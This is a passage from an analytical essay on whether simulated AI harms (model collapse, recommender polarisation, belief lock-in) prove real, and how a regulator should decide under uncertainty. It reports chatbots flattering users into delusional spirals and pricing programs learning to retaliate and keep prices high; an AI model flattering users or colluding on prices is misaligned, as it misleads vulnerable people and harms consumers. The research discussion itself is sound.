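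YouTube changed its recommendation algorithm in 2019, years before these experiments. Liu and colleagues note that earlier versions may have radicalised people and that YouTube may have fixed the problem in response to criticism. They partly addressed this by making their slanted recommendations more one-sided than YouTube's current ones. But nobody can now test the old algorithm on the users of that time, so it may never be clear whether the change prevented a harm or responded to a false alarm.

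### AI models trained on AI output

Companies train language models largely on text from the internet, and a growing share of that text comes from language models. This could damage models over several generations, a problem known as "model collapse." In the best-known demonstration, by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), models trained on the output of earlier models got steadily worse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) explains that each model in that setting learned only from the previous model's output, and that even a simple bell curve collapses under those conditions.

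The heights of 100 people are enough to show why. Suppose that heights vary with a standard deviation of 7 cm. The average of 100 measured heights will then typically miss the true average by about 0.7 cm. A "model" that has learned this average invents 100 new heights around it, a second model learns the average of those, and so on. Every generation inherits the errors of all the earlier ones and adds a new one of about the same size. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $n$ the number of heights in each batch and $G$ the number of generations, the expected squared error is

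$$G\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

After 100 generations, the typical error has grown tenfold, to 7 cm.

The assumption that carries this result is that each generation throws away the data that came before. Now suppose that every model learns from the original measurements plus everything that later models have invented. The newest batch is only $1/G$ of the total, so its error counts for only $1/G$ as much, and the expected squared error becomes

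$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{G^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The typical error never exceeds 0.9 cm, no matter how many generations follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), named after this limit, calls the version that keeps the data arguably much more realistic. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) had already reported that keeping real and synthetic data together avoids collapse, though some earlier researchers had concluded that it only delays it.

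*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that collapse generally persists when developers mix real and synthetic data, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that it can be worse in bigger models. This seems to contradict the result on keeping the data, because in the heights example the synthetic share grows to 99% of the pool after 100 generations.

Much of the contradiction arises because the damaged model is being compared with different things. After 100 generations, the pool contains 10,000 heights and the typical error is 0.9 cm, only slightly worse than the first model's 0.7 cm, so nothing has collapsed. But 10,000 real heights would have given an error of 0.07 cm, about a thirteenth of the size, so the synthetic data is a very poor substitute for real data. *Strong Model Collapse* makes the second kind of comparison, holding the total amount of data fixed and comparing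 a mixture of real and synthetic data with real data alone. *Position* (2025), a paper about what the term "model collapse" means, focuses on whether errors grow without limit. It adds that, in one well-known proof, keeping a minimum share of real data is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

Later work narrowed the dispute but did not settle it. *When Models Don't Collapse* proves that keeping all the data can prevent collapse if the models are sufficiently well behaved, but also that some models collapse severely even when all the data is kept. In August 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* still described collapse as inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data, and reported that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it.

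Researchers have meanwhile worked on countermeasures, such as choosing carefully which real data to mix in. Keeping the original data is probably worthwhile whoever is right, because it costs little and can also help with other problems. The warning was useful even though its most alarming form depended on a training procedure that developers had good reason to avoid.

### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

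In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that leave their prices to a learning program. Each program used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. It keeps a table with an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of how much profit it will make in the long run if it charges price $a$ in situation $s$, where the situation is the prices that everyone charged last time. After each round it corrects the estimate:

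$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\text{profit} + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

$\alpha$ is how quickly new experience replaces old, $\delta$ is how much future profit counts, and $s'$ is the situation the new prices create. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tries another at random, which is called exploration.

The programs ended up charging more than competing sellers would, although nobody had told them to and they couldn't communicate. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes how they kept prices high. When one program cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and then both slowly raised their prices again.

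A made-up example shows why retaliation can keep prices high. Two petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price and €600 at the competitive price. A station that undercuts the other earns €1,500 for a day, a gain of €500. If the other station retaliates, both drop to €600, and each day of low prices costs the undercutter €400. Two such days cost it €800, more than it gained. A program that records yesterday's prices can learn from experience that undercutting loses money.

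The simulated collusion turned out to be fragile. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reviews studies in which it disappeared when the programs explored enough, or broke down when researchers moved trained programs to a market unlike the one they had learned in. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), other researchers traced it to the way Q-learning updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. The 2025 review also found little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in real pricing.

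The high prices themselves were less fragile. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* cites a simulation in which a more advanced version of Q-learning gave similar results. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds high prices even without threats. In its model, each firm estimates how its sales respond to its own price, then charges the price that looks most profitable. If the firms ignore each other and happen to raise their prices together, neither loses many customers, and each may conclude that its customers are willing to pay more.

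*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against equating high algorithmic prices with collusion. Customers pay too much in either case, but a remedy aimed at retaliation won't help if the algorithms aren't retaliating.

German petrol stations provided the first good evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) didn't know which stations had bought it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes fell around the time the software became available.

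Comparing stations with and without the software could still mislead, because a station might adopt it for reasons that also affect its profit margins, such as a new road nearby. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each station. Headquarters' decision makes a station more likely to have the software but should depend little on that station's local conditions.

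In the study, adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. This pattern is hard to explain unless the software weakened competition. If the software had only helped stations understand their customers, margins should also have risen at stations with no competitors and at stations whose competitors had not adopted it.

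But they don't confirm that the stations' programs had learned to retaliate, because Assad and colleagues inferred from prices which stations had the software and didn't observe how it worked. Research on other markets suggests additional mechanisms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises findings that prices rise for everyone when only some sellers can change theirs quickly, and that repricing on Amazon follows patterns consistent with collusion without an agreement. It also notes that most of the research covers markets with two firms, whereas theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion gets harder as more firms join.

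Calvano and colleagues published their simulation after the software had been on sale in Germany for about three years. Assad and colleagues circulated the first version of their field study the same year, so anyone waiting for confirmation before acting on the simulation would have had preliminary field evidence within months, although the journal version did not appear until 2024.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that collusion in American law requires an agreement, so high prices are generally lawful if the programs that set them never communicated. The American cases so far have instead involved agreements between people. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement.

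The newer proposals differ in how much of the simulated harm they would prevent. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) lists measures from 2024 or 2025 in California, New York and the US Justice Department that it describes as complete bans on algorithms. It also lists a 2025 measure in Congress against communication between algorithms. A ban on communication wouldn't stop Calvano and colleagues' programs, which didn't communicate. A complete ban would, but it would also stop programs that make a market more competitive.

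### A population that hears its own opinions back

In the lock-in model, an AI adviser and a group of people learn from each other, and each person mistakes the adviser's view for independent evidence. Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times at each of three values of $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$, which must exceed 1 for the group to lock in. At 0.9, the group approached the truth. At 1.0, it also approached the truth but became overconfident. At 1.1, it settled on a false value in every run.

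The change is sudden because this quantity measures how much of an opinion remains after it passes from the crowd to the AI and back. At 0.9, the opinion loses a tenth of its strength each time and new evidence eventually outweighs it, but at 1.1 it gains a tenth each time, so people's early errors come to outweigh everything they observe later.

A large crowd crosses this threshold easily, but only if the AI gives each person the same weight, $\lambda_1$, however large the crowd is. Suppose instead that it divides a fixed amount of trust among them, as someone does who takes an average. Then $\lambda_1$ is $1/(N-1)$, the size of the crowd cancels out, and the condition becomes

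$$\lambda_2 > 1$$

so the group locks in only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues mention in a footnote that people do discount large groups, and that a poll of five million may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. The footnote matters a lot for how worried anyone should be.

The simulation with language models has a different weakness. Its artificial people drifted towards an extreme, but the instructions for updating their opinions may well explain some of the extremism. Each artificial person was told to take an "unambiguous stance", not to call the issue complex, and to state the opinion in under ten words. Running the simulation without those instructions would be a simple robustness check.

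*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) adds to the doubt. It matched every human participant with a simulated one that had the same demographic and personality traits. The simulated participants changed their opinions more often than the people did, but by less. Without a participant's starting opinion, the models couldn't predict the final one at all. This is worrying for a simulation that runs for 200 rounds and drifts further from real opinions as it goes.

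These errors can also understate the harm. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations that real and simulated users had with chatbots. The simulated users flattered more than the chatbots did, while the real users flattered less. But flattery by one side encouraged flattery by the other only when the user was human. A simulation might therefore miss a feedback loop that occurs in real conversations.

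Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted concepts, such as "climate change", from the messages and measured how varied these were. Their main tests covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion. They reasoned that if the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and should start to fall faster whenever OpenAI replaces a model with one trained on newer human data.

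Over time, the variety of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The three replacements gave stronger support, because variety turned downwards at each one on the main measure. Another test followed individual heavy users and allowed for differences between them. All six versions of this test pointed towards less variety after a replacement, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one wasn't ($p = .07$).

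Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the date a model is replaced suggests that the new model caused it. This is a sensible design, but something else may have changed on the same day, and researchers can't tell from it which feature of the new model mattered. The model had newer training data, but it may also have been better at some tasks or phrased its answers differently, and people may have asked different questions as a result. Qiu and colleagues write that they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred.

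Even a perfect version of this analysis wouldn't show lock-in, because it measures what people write about, not what they believe or whether their beliefs are true. People who all ask about the same election could still disagree about who should win. In their lay summary, Qiu and colleagues report the drops after new releases and warn of a threat to innovation and critical thinking, but they leave out the rise among GPT-3.5 users.

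Qiu and colleagues think there is enough evidence to study the problem further and to start developing remedies. They suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments on their own chatbots, and that outsiders use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. Such an experiment could give some users a model trained on recent opinions and others a model that wasn't. This would isolate the effect of that training, which researchers can't do with WildChat.

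### What separated the models that held up?

| Simulated harm | Assumption that carries it | What the data show so far | What people did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations narrow behaviour and polarise opinion | The system mistakes its own influence for taste; for polarisation, viewing also changes opinions | Liu and colleagues found that slanted recommendations changed viewing but had no detectable effect on attitudes in a short session | YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 |
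| AI models degrade on AI output | New synthetic data replaces the old data | Degradation is real under that assumption; keeping the data limits it for many models but not all | Researchers developed countermeasures |
| Pricing programs learn to charge high prices | Sellers use programs that learn to retaliate and explore little | Assad and colleagues found higher margins where all competing stations adopted; how the software did it is unknown | Prosecutors pursued agreements between people; legislators considered broader rules |
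| A population locks in to a false belief | People treat the AI as independent, and trust is above the threshold | Qiu and colleagues found less variety after model changes, but mixed trends and no measure of false belief | Qiu and colleagues called for experiments and remedies |

The pricing simulations have held up best, at least in their prediction that prices would rise. The prediction of model collapse held up under its stated conditions, though those conditions may be unusual. The most popular claim about recommenders held up poorly, and the question of lock-in remains open.

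One difference between these simulations is whether they had to imitate people. The pricing simulations ran working pricing programs, and the small language models trained on their own output were real language models. Researchers can get the surrounding market or the data wrong, but they don't have to guess how the program or model behaves. The claims about polarisation and lock-in require a rule for how people change their minds. So does the model of delusional spiralling, although researchers can measure the chatbot's behaviour directly.

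Several of the models also left out something that works against the harm. The first simulations of model collapse omitted the old data, and the pricing simulations mostly omitted a third and fourth competitor. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and knowledge that an AI gains independently of people could pull the group in their lock-in model back towards the truth. When a simulation produces a runaway feedback loop, a good first check is to add the most obvious counteracting factor and run it again.

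The quality of the test matters as much as the quality of the model. The German data could have contradicted the simulations in several ways, for instance if margins had risen as much at stations without competitors. A fall in the variety of people's messages is much easier to explain without lock-in. A model may pass an easy test by chance, so "held up" means more for pricing than it could for lock-in on the present evidence.

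### Four remembered cases are not a sample

These are famous cases rather than a random sample of simulated harms, and a simulation may become famous because someone later confirmed the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers simulate 100 harms, of which 20 are real. If people remember 80% of the real ones and 10% of the rest, they remember 16 real harms and 8 false alarms. Two-thirds of the harms they remember are then real, compared with one-fifth of all those simulated.

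People who cite model collapse as a warning seldom mention the older case of lock-in. Economists argued that a market could get stuck with an inferior standard because everyone already used it, and their usual example was the QWERTY keyboard. *what is lock in*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes researchers who looked for the effect in a laboratory and found no examples. They concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace".

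Selection can also skew the list toward false alarms. People remember widely publicized warnings that came to nothing, and a harm that people prevent looks like a false alarm afterwards. Including other fields would also change the list, since chemists predicted ozone depletion before anyone observed the ozone hole.

A fair estimate of how often simulated harms turn out to be real would require choosing the simulations before knowing how they fared. Someone could take every paper from one conference in, say, 2018 that simulated a social harm, write down what each predicted, and look for evidence on every prediction. Many predictions would probably have no evidence either way, because nobody tested them. Even that would be useful to know, since regulators who read about a new simulated harm currently have no idea what the rate is.

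## When is it worth acting before confirmation?

Regulators may not know how often simulated harms turn out to be real, but they still have to decide what to do about each one. People routinely act on simulations of storms. Palmer and Richardson (2014) give the usual rule in *Decisions, decisions…!*: if protection costs a tenth of what the storm would destroy, it is worthwhile whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%. The same rule works for a simulated harm from a chatbot, though forecasters have the advantage of checking their probabilities against the weather every day.

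### The threshold for action

Let $p$ be the probability that a harm is real, $L$ its size if it is, $r$ the share of it that a measure would prevent, and $C$ the measure's cost. The measure is worth taking if

$$p\,r\,L > C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. $L$ and $C$ must be in the same unit, and $C$ includes whatever users lose, such as a version of the chatbot they preferred.

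In an example with invented numbers, a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that chatbot flattery causes delusional spirals on a serious scale. If it does, the harm would be 100 units. A less flattering default would prevent half of that harm, but its drawbacks would amount to 10 units. Her threshold for acting is a probability of $10/(0.5 \times 100)$, or 0.20. Her estimate is below that, so she should leave the default alone.

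Then she reads about a simulation that produced the harm. Suppose its builders had so much freedom that they would have found a harmful result with probability 0.9 if the harm is real and 0.6 if it isn't. The Bayes factor is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Her odds go from 1:9 to 1.5:9, which raises her probability from 0.1 to about 0.14.

Suppose instead that the model had passed robustness analysis and its numbers came from measurements, so that the two probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2. The Bayes factor would be 4, and her probability would rise to 4/13, or about 0.31. The table gives the expected benefit of the new default minus its cost, including for a version that costs only 4.

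| | Before any simulation | After the flexible model | After the robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the harm is real | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Net benefit if the default costs 10 | −5.0 | −2.9 | +5.4 |
| Net benefit if the default costs 4 | +1.0 | +3.1 | +11.4 |

If the change costs 10, only the robust model justifies it. If it costs 4, the threshold is 0.08, and the change was worth making before anyone ran a simulation. A simulation should change the decision only if the threshold lies between the old probability of harm and the new one. People can therefore argue about a model's quality when the answer would not affect their decision.

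A simulation that produces no harm can also matter. If the robust model had produced no harm, the Bayes factor would have been 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The regulator's probability would have fallen to about 0.03, and she should have dropped even the cheap version. A harmless result from the flexible model also has a Bayes factor of 1/4 (0.1/0.4). So even if a model produces harm so often that a harmful result is poor evidence of real harm, a harmless result from it can be quite good evidence against real harm.

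### Why the Bayes factor tends towards 1

A simulation is evidence about people only because modellers base their assumptions partly on what they know about people. This makes the simulation more likely to show a harm if the harm is real. If the assumptions had no connection to the world, the simulation would be equally likely to show the harm whether or not it was real, and the result would have a Bayes factor of 1, meaning it would not be evidence either way.

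A simulated harm is weaker evidence of a real one when the modeller is free to adjust the model. A modeller who expects a harm can treat its absence as a mistake in the program and keep changing the settings until it appears. She will then find a harmful result almost regardless of whether the harm is real, so the probability of that result approaches 1 in either case, and so does the ratio of the two probabilities.

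In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much the choice of setup matters when language models stand in for survey respondents. Cummins combined 28 pairings of model and setting with three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions, then compared the resulting 252 versions with the answers of 85 real people. The match varied a lot, and versions that did well by one measure often did badly by another. In a reanalysis of a published study, the correlation between simulated and human patterns of answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across 66 alternative versions.

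None of these versions simulated a harm, so they don't give a false-alarm rate for simulated harms. But Qiu and colleagues had to make similar choices when they instructed their artificial crowd. Cummins warns that researchers with no good basis for such choices could get essentially any result.

Selective publication has the same effect even if every model is good. Suppose that ten teams independently build robust models, and that only teams that find the harm publish. If the harm is real, at least one paper will almost certainly appear. If it isn't, the chance of at least one paper is still

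$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The news that somebody has published such a paper then has a Bayes factor of about 1.1, not 4, and should raise the regulator's probability that the harm is real from 10% to 11%. If she knew that nine other teams had found nothing, she would conclude that the harm was almost certainly not real.

Agreement between published models is weaker evidence when they share assumptions. Konigsberg's reconstruction shares Chandra and colleagues' assumptions, so it adds little evidence about users. Two independent robust models would have a combined Bayes factor of 16, which would raise her probability from 10% to 64%.

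Modellers could fix their settings in advance and publish every version they ran. They could also estimate the false-alarm rate by simulating products whose effects are already known, provided that whoever chose the assumptions didn't know which products had turned out to be harmful. Until someone does this, any Bayes factor for a simulation is a judgement about how easily its builders could have found the harm even if it weren't real. Chandra and colleagues' result probably has a Bayes factor not far above 1 for the claim that real users often spiral, because almost any model in which a trusting user hears what she wants to hear will produce some false certainty.

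### Is it better to test first?

Suppose that the regulator has seen only the flexible model, so $p$ is 1/7, and that changing the default costs 10. If she has to decide now, she does nothing. If she could first commission a perfect study of real users, it would find the harm one time in seven, and she would then change the default for a net gain of $50-10$, or 40. Otherwise she would still do nothing. The average gain from the study is therefore 40/7, or about 5.7.

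This is the value of information, and it is the most she should pay for the study. If the study costs 1, and the delay forfeits a fifth of the benefit, the gain from acting on a confirmed harm falls from 40 to 30. The study is then worth

$$\frac{30}{7} - 1 \approx 3.3$$

Real studies are less reliable. If the study would report the harm with probability 0.8 when it is real and 0.2 when it isn't, it is worth about 2.9 before subtracting costs and delay, and 0.7 after. If no result could raise her probability above 0.20, the study would be worth nothing for this decision.

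This reasoning also applies to simulations. When the regulator's probability was 10%, neither result from the flexible model could have raised it above 20%, so she had no reason to pay for that model to help her decide on the expensive default. The robust model had a 26% chance of producing a harmful result, which would make the change worth 5.4, so commissioning that model was worth up to 1.4.

If the robust model has already raised her probability to 0.31, the alternative to testing is to change the default immediately. Testing first saves her the cost of the measure if the harm turns out not to be real. In return she pays for the study, $k$, and accepts the harm that occurs in the meantime. If $f$ is the share of the benefit that the delay forfeits, a perfect test is worth doing first when

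$$(1-p)\,C > k + p f r L$$

At $p = 4/13$, the saving is 6.9. If the delay removes a fifth of the benefit, waiting loses her 4.1, so she should test first. If it removes half, waiting loses her 8.7, so she should act at once.

Doctors face the same choice when a test would delay treatment or carry risks. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, and should treat without testing above the higher one. The next table gives both thresholds for the regulator, assuming a perfect study that costs 1 and a default that costs 10.

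| Share of the benefit that delay forfeits | Do nothing if $p$ is below | Test first if $p$ is between | Act at once if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 2.5% and 90% | 90% |
| A fifth | 3.3% | 3.3% and 45% | 45% |
| Half | 6.7% | 6.7% and 26% | 26% |
| Seven tenths | 20% | never | 20% |

Waiting for evidence is the best policy over a very wide range of $p$ if the evidence arrives quickly. By the last row, that range has disappeared, and the simple threshold of 0.20 applies again. The cost of the measure also matters. If the new default cost only 1, a study at the same price could never save the regulator more than it cost, and she should change the default without one, provided that $p$ is above 2%.

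### Does waiting produce evidence?

Waiting makes sense only if someone will learn something in the meantime. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a planner who introduces a new technology into one sector after another while watching for a disaster. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so under most conditions she expands slowly at first and faster later. She holds back because some sectors won't be able to give up the technology if the disaster comes, not because she is averse to risk.

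Years without a detected harm can be rather weak evidence against it, though. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 31% chance that the harm is real, and a real harm would have about a 10% chance of being detected each year. It would take five or six years without a detection to bring her estimate below 20%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns about harms as time passes, whether or not anyone is using the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and also considers the case where harms are discovered only through real use. In that case, delaying adoption reveals nothing about the harms, and faster adoption can be better.

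Suppose, using invented numbers, that a product brings benefits of 1 a year but has a 35% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 a year. Using it for only one year isn't worthwhile, because the expected value is $1 - 0.35 \times 4 = -0.4$. But if a year of full use reveals whether the product is harmful, people can withdraw it if it is and keep it if it isn't. The 65% chance of gaining 1 in the second year adds 0.65, so the expected value over two years is 0.25. This works only if they can withdraw the product. If they can't, Gans finds that a planner generally has reason to hold back, although some early use may still be worthwhile for what it reveals.

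Gans's assumption seems closer to the truth for harms too rare to show up in a trial. But use reveals a harm only if someone is looking for it. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users when OpenAI published its estimate of how many of them show signs of psychosis or mania.

Waiting for better evidence is also safer before a product is released than after. If a developer delays a release, nobody is exposed to the possible harm while researchers investigate, but users of a chatbot already on sale remain exposed while the developer waits to change it.

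### Decisions that are hard to undo

Economists worked out how irreversibility affects such choices by thinking about wilderness. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses the example of a forest that its owner can clear for farming now or later. Nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is. Keeping it is worth 320 if it proves very valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later is worth 140 either way.

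Suppose the chances are even. A promise to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average, while waiting to find out and then choosing the better use is worth 230. Clearing the forest immediately therefore has to be worth more than 230, though an analyst who overlooked the option of waiting would require only 190. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher introduced the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry also introduced it that year.

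The value of waiting may not matter much in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which including that value justified more conservation, but made considerably less difference than estimating the forests' ordinary benefits correctly. A regulator may likewise gain more from a better estimate of how badly a spiral hurts people than from a refined theory of when to wait.

The forest example favours protection because only clearing is irreversible. With chatbots, both regulating and waiting can have irreversible effects. A suicide is permanent, and a person who has cut off her family during a delusion may not get them back. But a law can take years to repeal, and a small developer that closes because of it probably won't reopen. The OECD finds the same conflict in climate policy, where warming is irreversible and so is much of the spending to prevent it.

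Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked when the prospect of better science is a reason to protect people sooner, which would support one reading of the precautionary principle. They compared two societies that face the same risk from a substance that accumulates, such as carbon dioxide. Only one of them expects to learn more about the risk. That society has a reason to wait, because it can choose its sacrifices better once it knows more. It also has a reason to cut back now, because it might learn that the danger is severe only after the substance has built up.

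Which reason is stronger depends on how people value consumption. If $v$ is the wellbeing they get from it, their aversion to risk is $A = -v''/v'$ and their "prudence", the tendency to save more when the future is uncertain, is $P = -v'''/v''$. Gollier and colleagues show that better information justifies earlier protection only if $P$ is greater than $2A$. For the functions economists use most often, this means that each doubling of consumption must add more to wellbeing than the last. Some people may have such preferences, but this is a strong assumption. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) also concludes that only a restricted class of preferences appears to always favour precaution.

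When accumulated emissions can't be removed, the case for cutting back is stronger, but not always decisive. Gollier and colleagues cite work by Ulph and Ulph in which irreversible warming could justify higher emissions now. They also cite Kolstad's observation that a firm can't quickly undo its investment in pollution control if the pollution turns out to be harmless.

A measure that is easy to reverse avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose the regulator puts the probability that the harm is real at 31%, and the harm, the benefit and the cost of 10 are spread evenly over ten years. A perfect study takes two years and costs 1.

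- A fixed ten-year rule, adopted now without a study, is worth 5.4.
- Waiting for the study, and adopting the rule only if it confirms the harm, is worth 8.8.
- Adopting the measure now, and dropping it if the study finds no harm, is worth 9.9.

The temporary measure does best because it protects people during the two years without committing anyone to the remaining eight. It would lose this advantage if it stopped researchers from doing the study, as a ban might. If the regulator put the probability of harm at only 14%, she should wait for the study, because the measure's burdens would outweigh its expected benefits even over two years.

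Temporary rules also often become permanent. If the regulator doubts she can drop the measure later, she should treat it as a permanent rule.

### What if nobody can estimate the numbers?

For a harm that no one has observed, $p$ and $L$ may be little better than guesses. The economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Sunstein (2014), who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, describes regulators who face a wide range of estimates and can't say how likely any part of the range is. Putting precise numbers into a formula might then do more harm than good, by making a guess look like a finding.

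Sunstein's *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) recommends break-even analysis when benefits are hard to estimate. A regulator works out how large the benefits would have to be to justify the cost. The US Justice Department did this for a rule that gives wheelchair users more room in public toilets. For rooms whose doors open outwards, the costs exceeded the benefits the department could price by about $32.6 million a year. It expected disabled people to use these rooms about 677 million times a year, so the rule would break even if safety, independence and freedom from humiliation were worth just under 5 cents per use. For rooms with inward-opening doors, the figure was about $2.20. The department could therefore tell, without putting a dollar value on dignity, that the case for the outward-opening doors was much stronger.

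The same approach works for a simulated harm after a small rearrangement of the threshold:

$$pL > \frac{C}{r}$$

The left side is the expected harm, which contains the two numbers that nobody knows. The right side depends only on the measure. The figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | Cost $C$ | Share prevented $r$ | Expected harm needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 |
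| New default, if users barely mind | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| New default, if users mind a lot | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Ban | 60 | 0.9 | 67 |

Suppose experts agree only that $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.3 and that $L$ is between 100 and 200. The expected harm is then between 10 and 60. Whichever expert is right, the regulator should adopt the new default if users barely mind it, and she should reject the ban. The decision is uncertain only if users do mind the default, so she should find out how much they mind before commissioning another simulation.

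The order of the measures stays the same whatever $p$ and $L$ are, but it depends on $r$. In experiments, warning labels didn't reduce the influence of a flattering chatbot. If $r$ is zero for labels, no amount of expected harm would justify them. The order shows which measures need the least evidence, not which do the most good. If the harm were certain and large enough, a ban could be better than a milder measure that needs much less evidence to break even.

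In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that people who can't estimate a number can reliably give a range for it. Agencies failed to foresee that terrorists might use airliners as weapons, or that a tsunami might cause a nuclear meltdown, and in such cases an expert's upper limit would have been badly wrong. A range can also be too wide. *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* points out that some of the estimates in a range may reflect the self-serving arguments of private groups.

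Farber also warns that a break-even value can mislead regulators if they ask only whether the harm will probably exceed it. Suppose a measure is justified only if the expected harm is at least 20, and the harm will most likely be 5 but has a 5% chance of being 1,000. The measure is justified because the expected harm is about 55, even though the most likely harm is well below 20.

A break-even value doesn't always settle whether to act. In one of Sunstein's examples, a rule costs $5 billion and might prevent a financial crisis that would cost $1 trillion. The rule breaks even if it lowers the chance of a crisis by half a percentage point, but there may be no way to tell whether it does. Sunstein would then have the agency state the conditions under which the rule is worthwhile. The agency would still have to decide, but critics could see which assumption to challenge.

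For chatbots, the calculation can at least give researchers something specific to look for. Suppose that a less flattering ChatGPT would cost each of 800 million weekly users the equivalent of one cent a week in lost enjoyment, or $416 million a year in total, and that one severe spiral counts as $1 million of harm. The change would break even if it prevented 416 severe spirals a year, about one for every two million users. At ten cents a week, it would have to prevent 4,160. Surveys could narrow the estimate of lost enjoyment, and a developer could start to narrow the estimate of spirals prevented by comparing two large groups of users.

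## Is a merely possible harm a reason for precaution?

Even for a break-even calculation, a regulator must judge whether the expected harm is large enough, and for some simulated harms she may have no idea. Defenders of the precautionary principle think she may still have a duty to act. The principle is a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. Since the 1980s, governments have written versions of it into agreements on ozone-destroying chemicals, biodiversity and climate change.

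### A weak rule and a strong rule

Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* quotes a version of the principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments must not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a weak rule. A chatbot developer who followed it couldn't defend flattery merely by pointing out that nobody has proved it causes delusions, but she could still argue that the harm is unlikely or that preventing it would cost too much.

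A strong precautionary rule requires precaution against any serious hazard that is scientifically plausible. Steel describes the standard objection to precautionary rules as a dilemma in which weak versions are trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and strong versions are incoherent, because precautions carry risks too. Sunstein is a prominent source of the charge of incoherence. For example, if flattering chatbots could plausibly drive some users into delusion, and banning them could plausibly leave some isolated people with nobody to talk to, a strong rule would forbid both selling the chatbots and banning them. According to this objection, people overlook the contradiction because they tend to focus on one threat at a time.

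The charge of triviality is a little unfair. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticizes scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that an exposure causes harm. If some people do treat the lack of such evidence as a reason for inaction, a rule against doing so is useful.

The charge that precaution is incoherent, since precautions can cause harm too, is harder to answer. One proposed fix is to ignore harms that fall below a fixed standard of evidence, but Steel points out that this fails whenever the precaution's own harms also meet the standard. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests judging a precaution only against the danger it is meant to prevent. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection is being cautious, even if antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring the resistant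 bacteria in that decision. Likewise, a developer who makes a chatbot less agreeable has to consider the people who relied on it being agreeable.

Supporters of the principle also disagree about how to choose between options. Some favour the maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. Others want to minimise the greatest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from what would have been the best choice. In the previous section's invented example, a less flattering default would prevent half of a harm of 100 units. Suppose that the new default also has drawbacks equal to 45 units.

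| | Loss if the harm is real | Loss if it is not | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the default | 100 | 0 | 100 | 5 |
| Change the default | 95 | 45 | 95 | 45 |

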